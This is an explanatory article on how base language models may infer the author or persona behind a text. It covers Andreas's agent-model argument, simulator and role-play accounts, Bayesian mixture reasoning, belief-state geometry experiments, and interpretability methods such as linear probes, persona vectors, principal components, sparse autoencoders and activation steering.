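# How Base Language Models Represent the Authors and Personas Behind a Text

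## What a base model is and what is meant by an implied author

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of a text from the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as base models. Most of the documents a base model learns from were written by people, who differed in honesty, skill, background and character. These differences affect what people write, so a chemist and a crank will continue the same opening sentence in different ways. Training a network to predict text well therefore encourages it to detect what sort of person is writing. Researchers disagree about to what extent base models do this, and about how it changes when a developer turns the base model into an assistant.

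### Tokens, layers and activations

The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Formally, it is a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$, which assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$. In training, the network predicts each next token in real documents, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. To produce new text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

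Between input and output lie several dozen layers. In each of them, as Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains for readers from psychology, the model computes an internal state at every position of the sequence. These states are the activations, long lists of numbers. A layer does not overwrite the list it receives. It computes an update and adds it, so that each token has a running total, the residual stream:

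$$x_t^{(\ell+1)} = x_t^{(\ell)} + f_\ell\left(x_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, x_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $x_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at token $t$ as it enters layer $\ell$, and $f_\ell$ is what the layer computes. The function takes in only positions 1 to $t$, because attention at a given position cannot draw on later ones. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the last position, after the last layer. Anything it has extracted about the writer must pass through these activations to affect the text. If a researcher records them at the end of a prompt, the reply cannot have influenced them, because the model has not yet generated it.

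*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, documents a family of models whose data and intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training) are all public. The base models have 7 and 32 billion parameters. They were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" material chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens meant to extend the length of text they can handle. Chat training then consisted of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies; preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two replies; and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked chains of reasoning to prepare the models for these later stages. So if an assistant-like character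 turns up in an Olmo 3 base model, it may not have come from ordinary human writing.

A chat model answers a question, while a base model continues the document in which the question appears. The likely continuation may be an answer, the next question on the same exam paper, or a complaint that nobody has replied. A prompt alone can narrow these possibilities. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the usual method, in which a preamble introduces a helpful agent, some sample dialogue follows, and the base model then writes the agent's next turn. The model's parameters do not change. It is still predicting a document, which now looks like the transcript of a conversation with someone helpful.

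### Five things that are easily confused

Take a short forum post:

> My landlord says the building passed its fire inspection in March. "Passed first time, no problems," he wrote. I phoned the fire department. Nobody has inspected the place since 2019.

Suppose a user pastes this into a chat model and asks whether the building is safe.

The *real writer* is whoever typed the post. That may have been a tenant, or one of the landlord's competitors who made the whole thing up, and we can't tell which from the text. The *implied author* is the writer the post suggests, in this case a sceptical tenant who is willing to pick up the phone and is apparently truthful. This implied author is not lying even if a competitor invented the post. The idea comes from literary theory. In Seymour Chatman's 1978 work, a reader knows an author's intentions and personality only as the text represents them. *Detecting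 Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) takes the idea from Chatman and applies it to language models under the name "virtual author".

The landlord is a *character inside the text*. His sentence is false, and he probably knows it. The post contains that sentence, but the implied author does not endorse it, so anyone predicting the post has to expect one speaker inside the quotation marks and another after they close. The *Assistant* is another character, whose turn follows the user's question and who might reply that the post gives good reason for doubt. The *model* is the network that computes probabilities for the landlord's claim, the tenant's rebuttal and the Assistant's advice. Its ability to produce a speaker's words is not a reason to attribute that speaker's beliefs to it.

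Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, also distinguish the Assistant from both the network and the "AI assistant", their term for the whole deployed system. In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a user's interlocutor is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than as an abstract model or a piece of hardware. On that view, two chats with the same Assistant would involve two interlocutors.

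### Andreas's argument

Training corpora rarely label documents with their authors' states of mind, but Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models can learn to represent these states from the documents alone. He claims that when predicting text, models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced it, and of other agents it mentions. He also claims that these representations drive what the model writes, as a person's state of mind drives what the person writes.

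Andreas starts from how a corpus is produced. Someone with beliefs $B$ and desires $D$ forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and then produces an utterance $U$. The model has access only to $U$. The corpus is full of contradictions because its authors disagree, but a single document is mostly consistent because one person wrote it in one state of mind. The first half of a document is therefore evidence about $B$ and $D$, which help predict the second half (Bayes' rule gives the exact form). Andreas's example is a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Hardly anyone believes this, so to continue the sentence plausibly, a model must infer what else a person who did believe it would think.

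Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article is an unlabeled list of ten propositions from a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network on them. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token correctly identified the author type for 98% of held-out articles. That is probably close to the best possible accuracy. If each token is one proposition and the two belief sets are equally large with no overlap, then the first five propositions in one of every sixteen O-type articles will all come from the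 same set, and no method could do better than about 98%. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

For real text, Andreas relies on earlier experiments. In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings, and found a single neuron whose value distinguished positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy. Fixing the neuron at its highest or lowest value made the generated reviews positive or negative. Li and colleagues (2021) decoded the states of objects in stories and laboratory protocols from the representations of two pretrained models, with up to 97% accuracy. When they edited a beaker's representation from full to empty, the model stopped writing instructions to pour it out. Andreas counts this representation as a belief, but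 it may equally be a record of the scene that is not tied to anyone's beliefs.

His opening examples, in which a physicist named Pat correctly predicts the result of an experiment and a novice gets it wrong, are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model that wrote them had already been trained to follow instructions. Marks and colleagues give an example from an actual base model, the one underlying Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it the start of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David secretly wants the same job and writes her a lukewarm reference. This requires separate goals for the two characters, with Linda unaware of David's, but it is a single completion chosen to illustrate a point.

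Andreas makes only modest claims. He calls the representations found so far narrow slices, useful for specific tasks. He also shows a model generating contradictory text, in which someone never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, but two sentences later her mother always made it for her.

### Simulators and role play

The encyclopedia network as a whole was not an A-type author, because its next article might contradict its last. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus distinguishes the simulator, a fixed rule for how text continues, from the simulacra, the speakers and scenes produced when the rule runs. janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern a student taking an exam. The student's wrong answers don't show that the laws of physics failed to learn the material. In this account, beliefs and goals belong to the simulacra, so the same rule can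 produce two characters who want opposite things, and it can also end the scene they are in.

The essay bases this on the training objective. Training penalizes the network for giving a low probability to the token that came next, whether or not that token was true. This pushes the network to be realistic rather than correct, and to reproduce people's errors where people would make them. Training also doesn't reward the network for steering towards text that is easier to predict, because its own predictions never become its input during training. For these reasons, janus rejects the picture of an agent that simply loves playing roles, and holds that the role play has no agent behind it.

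Shanahan and colleagues reach a similar view while looking for a way to describe dialogue agents that keeps words like "believes" and "deceives" usable without ascribing human minds to software. In their simple version, the agent plays a character. In the refined version, it is like an improviser who has not settled on a part. It holds a "superposition" of simulacra, a probability distribution over all characters consistent with the conversation so far. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the agent to think of an object, questions it, has it reveal the object, and then regenerates that last reply. The agent will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start.

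The two accounts differ on what happens inside the network. Janus holds that training pushes the network to recover the rules behind the text, and describes a virtual author who controls the fictional characters and has intentions of its own, which is close to an implied author. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the system explicitly represents simulacra. They also count the sampling procedure and the user interface as part of the simulator, whereas janus mostly means the trained network. If experiments on activations found no trace of an author, the result would seriously weaken Andreas's account and janus would need to explain it, but the role-play account would be unaffected. Shanahan and colleagues are writing about base models, and they warn that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after fine-tuning.

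The word "simulator" can also suggest that the network runs a step-by-step model of the writer's mind, which is a stronger claim than the arguments support. Prediction training does not require such a model, because a shortcut that assigns the same probabilities gets the same score.

### Four predictions and a rival account

These views can be wrong in ways that an experiment would show. They predict that:

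1. A researcher can read traits of the implied author off the activations before the model has written any of its answer.
2. Changing those activations changes the text to match, as if a different author were writing.
3. A single base model has many personas available, and the context determines which of them writes.
4. Chat training favours one of these personas, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues build their persona selection model on this idea.

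A simpler explanation is that the model tracks topic and surface style, such as vocabulary, spelling and sentence length, and continues the text to match, without representing a person. Andreas acknowledges that someone may yet build a purely syntactic model that explains some of his cases.

The two accounts predict the same result on easy tests. Laubrock trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take activations as input, to tell human from AI authorship in German texts. The probes did well in six base models and their chat-trained versions, but so did classifiers that only count short sequences of words. When he asked the models directly who had written a text, their answers did not use the information the probes had found and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. A trait can therefore be readable from the activations without affecting the answer, so the second prediction needs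 its own test.

The older evidence has the same weakness. Favourable reviews contain favourable words, so a sentiment neuron may track wording. Andreas's encyclopedia has no style, but it was made by picking one of three sources and drawing every item from it, which is how a simple topic model works. Changing "author" to "topic" throughout would leave every figure the same. Hamilton compared 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that the most recent, gpt-3.5-turbo, kept using the same names, including Amara and Rachel, whatever kind of author the prompt specified. This seems to fit the fourth prediction, but all three models had already had instruction training, and Hamilton measured authorship by overlap in topics, so a narrowing of subject matter would give the same result.

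The accounts predict different results when style and topic stay fixed and the author's trait varies. If the model tracks only style and topic, a probe for honesty should fall to chance in that case, and a probe trained on one subject should fail on another. Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes, should change tone and vocabulary but not what the text asserts or which mistakes it makes. A base model should offer many styles without the linked beliefs and abilities that make up a character, and chat training should instil a house style without changing character more widely. This surface-only account may well be right about some traits and wrong about others, since formality is little more than style but a lie can be worded exactly like a true statement. The landlord and the tenant write about the same building in the same plain English. If a base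 model continues his messages with more false reassurance and her post with more checking, it is using information about the two speakers beyond style and topic.

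## How predicting the next word leads a model to infer the author

Suppose a predictor does use information about who is speaking. Probability theory then fixes how that information should enter the prediction:

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_{1:n}) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid w_{1:n})\; P(w_{n+1} \mid w_{1:n}, a)$$

Here $w_{1:n}$ is the text so far, $w_1$ to $w_n$, and $a$ runs over the possible authors, who may be types of writer rather than individuals. The first factor, $P(a \mid w_{1:n})$, is the probability that the author is $a$, given the text so far. The second is the probability that this author, having written that text, would write $w_{n+1}$ next. The sum, which statisticians call a mixture, weights each author's probability of writing $w_{n+1}$ by how likely that author is.

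When the next token appears, Bayes' rule revises the first factor:

$$P(a \mid w_{1:n+1}) = \frac{P(a \mid w_{1:n})\; P(w_{n+1} \mid w_{1:n}, a)}{P(w_{n+1} \mid w_{1:n})}$$

The denominator is the mixture's probability for that token, so an author's probability rises when the token is more likely under that author than under the mixture.

### A careful author and a careless one

Suppose half of the authors on a question-and-answer site are careful and half are careless. A careful author gives a true answer with probability 0.9, and a careless one with probability 0.4. Before any text has appeared, the chance that an answer will be true is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

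The author then cites a source. Careful authors do this with probability 0.6 and careless ones with probability 0.2, so the odds that the author is careful rise from 1:1 to 3:1. The probability that the author is careful is now 0.75, and the probability of a true answer is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.775. Next, the author makes a false claim, which careful authors do with probability 0.05 and careless ones with probability 0.3. Careless authors are six times as likely to do this, so the odds fall from 3:1 to 1:2. The probability that the author is careful falls to 0.33, and the probability of a true answer falls to 0.57.

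The citation may be unrelated to the later question. In this example, it affects the answer only by changing the model's estimate of who is writing.

The mixture formula is an identity, however, and would hold just as well with topics or star signs in place of authors. A model can produce the total on the left without computing the terms on the right. Experiments are needed to determine whether transformers, the type of network behind current language models, compute anything like those terms.

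### Inferring a hidden concept from examples

A base model given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and then "Marie Curie was", will usually continue with "Polish". It has picked up the task from the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) derives this ability from the mixture formula, with a hidden "concept" $\theta$ in place of the author. A concept might be the pattern of a Wikipedia biography, which goes from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the later sentences of a document, a model has to work out which concept the document follows, and a model that can do this may also be able to work out the concept behind a list of examples.

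The difficulty is that such a list is not a normal document. After "German", a biography would mention physics, not Gandhi. Xie and colleagues therefore asked when the right concept, $\theta^*$, still wins. They assumed that a hidden Markov model generates each document: a hidden state changes at random from step to step and emits tokens, and an observer sees only the tokens. The weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one, after $n$ examples, is then $\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta))$, where

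$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

If each example adds more evidence about the concept than the unnatural joins between examples remove, $r_n$ settles at a negative number and the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially. Longer examples help because they add evidence without adding joins.

To test this, they generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. They trained small transformers on the documents, along with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read one token at a time and carry a single state forward. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples in the prompt. With 64 examples of ten tokens and a 50-word vocabulary, a 4-layer transformer reached 60%, a 16-layer one 85% and an LSTM 96%. When the training documents all came from one concept, extra examples did not help.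 In-context learning also failed when the training documents had random transitions, and when the prompts followed concepts outside the original five. So these networks were selecting among hidden sources from their training data. If the same holds for authors, a base model can recognise only the kinds of writer in its training text, or perhaps new combinations of their traits.

The experiment measured only outputs and, like Andreas's encyclopedia, cannot show whether the model inferred an author or a topic. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists later work that explicitly describes in-context learning as topic modelling.

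A more direct objection is that real language models do not update as Bayes' rule requires. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), Falck, Wang and Holmes tested the martingale property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's current forecast must equal the average of its possible forecasts after one more observation, weighted by their probabilities. The two-author mixture satisfies this. Its initial forecast of a true answer is 0.65. There is a 40% chance of a citation, which would raise the forecast to 0.775, and a 60% chance of none, which would lower it to 0.57, so the weighted average is also 0.65. Large language models violated the property, and the researchers concluded that the models' in-context learning is not Bayesian. Xie and colleagues had already found that reordering the same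 four examples could change their small model's accuracy by 10 to 40%.

This is evidence against exact inference on unordered data. It is weaker evidence about whether models infer authors, because order matters in ordinary text. For example, a correction means something different before a false claim than after it. A model could roughly estimate a text's author, giving too much weight to recent sentences, and still fail the same test.

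### Belief states in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the hidden variable inside the network. They too used hidden Markov models, so they could calculate what an ideal observer would infer after every token. They call this the belief state, a list $\eta$ of probabilities, one for each hidden state. When token $x$ arrives, the list becomes

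$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to the next. Dividing by $\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}$, the sum of the entries of $\eta\, T^{(x)}$, makes the new list add up to one. If the hidden state never changes, this is the Bayes update for a document with one author. If it can change, the rule also covers a text such as the tenant's post, where the landlord speaks for one sentence.

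One of the processes Shai and colleagues studied, Mess3, has three hidden states. A belief about which state it is in consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points an observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers trained a small transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the ideal beliefs. The fractal appeared in the projected activations, emerging gradually over training. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each activation had the wrong label, the projected points clustered at the centre of the triangle.

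In Mess3, belief states and next-token probabilities carry the same information, so a network that represented only its next prediction would produce the same picture. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. This process has 36 distinct belief states, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit), against 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The beliefs were readable only from all layers together. The last layer alone did not hold them, which makes sense because it only has to predict the next token.

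The author is often this sort of variable. Careful and careless writers will both put "Paris" after "The capital of France is", so which of them is writing hardly matters for the next word, though it does matter for the text a few sentences later.

A later paper, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), reports that on Mess3 the ideal fractal appears only at the end of the network. Partway through, after attention has gathered information from earlier tokens, the fractal is different because attention gives less weight to tokens further back. Later computation corrects this intermediate result, so the network arrives at the ideal beliefs without applying the update rule token by token.

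A writer also has many traits, which complicates the inference. A full belief about ten yes-or-no traits needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, but if the traits are independent, ten numbers are enough. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found that transformers trained on several independent hidden processes at once keep a separate belief about each, in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this to two processes that respond to each other, as two people in a conversation do, and a linear probe recovered both beliefs with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. A base model may therefore estimate skill, honesty and other traits separately, with no single variable for the author. But real traits are correlated, and these results do not settle how a network divides them up.

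All of these networks were tiny and were trained only on artificial sequences. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, took six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters and, without further training, gave them sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, written as the letters F, Q and V. After 5,000 to 10,000 letters, the models' predictions had stopped improving, and linear probes recovered the belief states with a best $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers also compared the probes with rules that use only the last few letters. The largest model's output was typically no better than a rule using the last three to five, but for two of the four families of process, the belief state could be read more accurately from the model's activations than even from the true next-letter probabilities. The researchers had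 chosen processes that the models could predict well, so these figures are probably near the favourable end of the range.

Natural text is harder to test because nobody knows its hidden variables. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, apply the mixture formula to models reading stories and define a belief state over six emotions, but a story has no true value to check that belief state against. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a hidden variable himself. He had the base model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while he steered it at each token along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction lasted about 20 tokens on average, then switched to one of its two neighbours. A new transformer, trained only on the resulting text, tracked the ideal belief about the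 active direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. It identified the direction correctly 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with full access to Gemma-2-2B.

Most of this did not depend on knowing the ring. A second transformer, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached 0.41 on the same documents. The two were indistinguishable up to the first switch in each document. That opening stretch is the relevant comparison for a text with one author, which has no switches to anticipate. Doing well there depends on adding up evidence across tokens, because each token in Jerpelea's text carried very little. Both transformers evidently did this. Jerpelea did not test whether the resulting estimate affects what the network writes.

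### Text that carries marks of its source

In these experiments the network had to infer the source from the text, but researchers can also label the source in the text and see how the network uses the label. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a base model, on definitions of invented aliases for famous people. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Separate documents contained questions and answers that used only the alias ("What did xyz do?" "Queen"). The two tags were random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other never did.

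In a second stage, they trained the model only on definitions of new aliases. All the new definitions were correct, and the two tags appeared equally often. The model then answered questions about a new alias better when its definition had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference, so it came from what the model had learned about the tags in the first stage. The effect was small but consistent, and it also appeared in three other model families. When the researchers weakened the link between tag and accuracy to 95%, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition was right.

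Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that a linear probe on the activations at a question could not identify which tag had introduced the alias. This is evidence against the model recalling where it learned a fact and discounting the bad source. They suggest that the first stage changed how the model learns, so that a parameter update on a reliable-looking definition also improves the answers to matching questions. But on direct questions about who an alias was, definitions with a tag the model had never seen worked better than those with the reliable tag, which no simple account of trust explains. The effect of the tags operates across documents during training, while the mixture formula describes inference within one document.

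The pretraining method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts a web address before each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%, so that the finished model can work without one. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares three kinds of label. A model trained on 60 billion tokens with web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without them, averaged over nine tasks. Neither topic and format labels nor educational quality scores made a noticeable difference to training speed.

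In the formula, a label supplies part of $P(a \mid w_{1:n})$ before the first word. Labels for topic and format helped less than the address, which suggests that addresses carry information beyond topic and format. One candidate is the identity of the site and its usual writers. But a full address often also contains words from the page's title, so the comparison cannot isolate the author.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that, in experiments with artificial languages, models pretrained with labels were worse at inferring a text's hidden properties from a short stretch of it than those pretrained without them. This would be expected if pretraining on unlabelled text trains a model to make this inference and adding labels reduces that training.

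### One shared estimate or many separate cues

The usual argument from good prediction to an internal author estimate relies on what statisticians call sufficiency. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) defines a summary $s$ of the text as predictive sufficient if

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_{1:n}) = P(w_{n+1} \mid s(w_{1:n}))$$

A perfect predictor's internal representation should contain a summary of everything in the text that bears on the next token. If the author affects the next token, the summary has to reflect that.

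This doesn't prove that a model must represent the author, because the next-token probabilities are themselves a sufficient summary for predicting the next token, and they need not include any information about an author. A recurrent network, like the one Andreas trained on his encyclopedia, must store everything it will later use in one state. A transformer can look back at every earlier position each time it predicts, so it can gather the cues again without ever storing a conclusion about who is writing. A low prediction error also doesn't guarantee good inference. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the LSTM predicted ordinary documents slightly worse than the 16-layer transformer (a loss of 1.35 against 1.33) but did much better on prompts that required inferring the concept.

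The contrast between "inferring the author" and "using cues" is also less clear than it sounds. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate in the two-author example is a sum of cues:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{careful} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{careless} \mid \text{text})} = \log 1 + \log 3 - \log 6 = -\log 2$$

The three terms come from the even starting odds, the citation and the false claim. A network that adds up cues may therefore be estimating the author. This depends on whether it adds them once and uses the total for every prediction, or keeps separate sums for whether the next answer is true, whether a citation follows and how words are spelled. With enough training data, the two designs can make the same predictions on familiar text.

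The two accounts' predictions differ when a cue is new. Suppose further training pairs an invented sign-off with the bad spelling typical of careless authors, but never with a factual claim. If the model uses one shared estimate, the sign-off should also lower the chance of a true answer, whereas separate sums should leave that chance unchanged. An experiment with invented arithmetic, which belongs with the evidence on truthful authors, uses a similar design.

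Researchers can also distinguish a shared estimate of the author from separate sums by changing the model's activations. If the model uses a shared estimate, raising the estimated probability that the author is careful from 0.33 to 0.75 should raise the chance of a true answer from 0.57 to 0.775 and the chance of another citation from 0.33 to 0.5. With separate sums, a researcher could change one prediction without changing the other.

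*Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary transformers with a version that had to compress its examples into a short list of numbers before it saw the question. Each task had a known hidden variable, such as the weights of a linear equation. In the compressed version, the researchers could usually read off the hidden variable, and when they changed it, the model gave the answers that fit a different value. The ordinary transformers were about as accurate, but the researchers found nothing in them that they could manipulate in this way. These were small networks trained to answer a single query, not to predict text, and the search might have missed a variable spread over many layers and positions.

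Balcells and colleagues had more success with pretrained language models. When they replaced the belief state in the activations at the last ten positions with a different one, the model's next-letter predictions shifted to match the new belief. Substituting a random belief did not have this effect. But next-letter probabilities are a linear function of the belief, so the edit may have worked by changing them directly. They also made edits that changed the belief but not the next-letter probabilities. These changes persisted into later layers, but it is unresolved whether they affect any prediction beyond the next letter. An estimate of the author would have to affect later predictions, since a writer's carelessness may not show until several sentences later.

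## How researchers look for an author or persona in a model's activations

To check whether a base model carries an estimate of the author, researchers first look for a candidate among the thousands of numbers at each layer, using linear probes, differences between average activations, principal components and sparse autoencoders. They then change the candidate, which is called steering, and see whether the text changes as it would with a different author. Much of this work began with chat models, which adopt a persona when told to. Because base models don't, researchers have to elicit personas from them in other ways, which introduce biases.

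### Linear probes

A linear probe needs a set of texts, a label for each text and the activations the model computes on it. Suppose the label is 1 for a careful author and 0 for a careless one. The researcher picks a layer and reduces each text to a single vector $x$, by taking the activations at the last token or averaging over all tokens. Logistic regression then fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$ in

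$$P(\text{careful} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

so that the correct labels get high probabilities. The product $w \cdot x$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Finally, the researcher measures the probe's accuracy on texts left out of the fitting.

Researchers test a probe on held-out texts to check that it has found something general. When activations have more dimensions than there are training texts, a linear classifier can almost always separate those texts perfectly, even if the labels are random. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had a small chat model, Gemma 3 4B, write 270 introductions to research articles, half under a British persona and half under a Chinese one. They averaged each layer's 2,560 activations over the tokens of each text, fitted probes to 216 texts and kept 54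 for the test. They chose layer 18 using only the training texts, and the probe there classified all 54 test texts correctly.

A property that a probe can read may still play no part in what the model writes, as Belinkov warns in his survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021). In this case, Jackson and colleagues found no significant differences in grammar or hedging between the full British and Chinese texts. The probe could also have succeeded without the model inferring anything about an author. Every prompt stated the nationality, and attention lets each token of the reply draw on the prompt, so the probe may have picked up a stored instruction. To test for an implied author, researchers have to keep the label out of everything the model reads.

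### Differences between averages

A simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations for each group of texts and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ is the average over texts with the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ the average over texts without it. In a layer with only two activations, if careful texts average (2, 1) and careless texts average (0, 1), the direction is (2, 0). The second number cancels because it is the same in both groups. The direction keeps only the differences between the groups, including any the researcher didn't mean to capture.

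A difference of means can give a different direction from a probe's weights. Logistic regression gives the most weight to whatever separates the labels most reliably, even if the difference is tiny, while a difference of means mostly reflects the largest shifts.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) turns this subtraction into an automated method that starts from a trait's name and a short description. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a strong chat model writes pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed ahead of a conversation. For impoliteness, one prompt asks for harsh answers and the other for respectful ones. The model under study then answers the same questions under both prompts. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers discard answers that don't show what the prompt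 asked for. For each kind of prompt, they average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, then subtract one average from the other. The uses listed in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) include monitoring a model's character and suppressing unwanted traits after fine-tuning.

Each vector stands for a single trait, such as evil or sycophancy, which is narrower than the word "persona" suggests. The subtraction produces a vector for any two sets of text, so the vector's existence proves nothing without a further test of what it does.

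### Principal components and sparse autoencoders

Both methods so far need the researcher to name a trait in advance. Principal component analysis starts instead from many personas and finds the directions along which they differ most. Write $r_i$ for the average activations of persona $i$, and $\bar{r}$ for the average over all personas. The first component is the direction $u$, of length 1, that maximises

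$$\sum_i \left(u \cdot (r_i - \bar{r})\right)^2$$

The second principal component is the direction perpendicular to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. For example, four personas at (2, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1.2) and (1, 0.8) have an average of (1, 1). Their squared distances from the average add up to 2 along the first axis and 0.08 along the second, so the first component is (1, 0) and accounts for 96% of the variation.

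Lu and colleagues studied 275 roles, including editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they asked a chat model 240 questions under five different prompts and averaged its activations over the 1,200 answers. In the three models they studied, between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among roles.

Lu and colleagues had to name the components themselves by looking at which roles lay at each end, and they put question marks on several of their labels for the third component. The components depend on the list of roles. If half of the roles had been pirates, the first component might have separated pirates from everyone else, and if all of the roles had been equally honest, no component would have shown honesty. The components accounted for only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest probably concerns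 the content and syntax of the replies.

A sparse autoencoder does not need a list of personas either. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild each activation vector $h$ from a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i(h)\, d_i$$

The amounts $a_i(h)$ are zero or positive, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total of the amounts, so only a few directions, called features, are active on any one token. In the two-number example, a dictionary containing (1, 0) and (0, 1) would rebuild the careful average (2, 1) as two units of the first feature and one unit of the second. Real dictionaries usually contain many more features than the layer has dimensions.

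Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. This can reveal a kind of speaker that nobody thought to look for. But a feature that is active on sarcastic posts might track sarcastic authors, sarcastic quotations or discussions of sarcasm, and the top examples may not show which. A trait can also be split over several features, or lie partly in what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so a model may represent honesty even if no honesty feature is found.

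### Steering

All four methods produce directions, and steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces each activation vector $h$ with

$$h + c\,\mu\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\lVert v \rVert$ is the length of $v$, so the fraction is a direction of length 1. The number $\mu$ is the average length of the layer's activation vectors, and $c$ sets the strength of the push as a fraction of that length. In the example, $v$ is (2, 0) and the unit direction is (1, 0). If $\mu$ is 10 and $c$ is 0.2, the activation moves by 2 along the first axis. A vector at (0, 1), the careless average, would land exactly on the careful average, (2, 1).

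In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) added the factor $\mu$ to Chen and colleagues' formula because they were comparing checkpoints whose activations differ greatly in length. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, they set $c$ to 0.5 for three traits and 0.3 for humour, so the push was up to half as long as a typical activation vector. Pushes this large can damage the text, and in one set of tests the judge gave steered passages average coherence scores between 52 and 78 out of 100.

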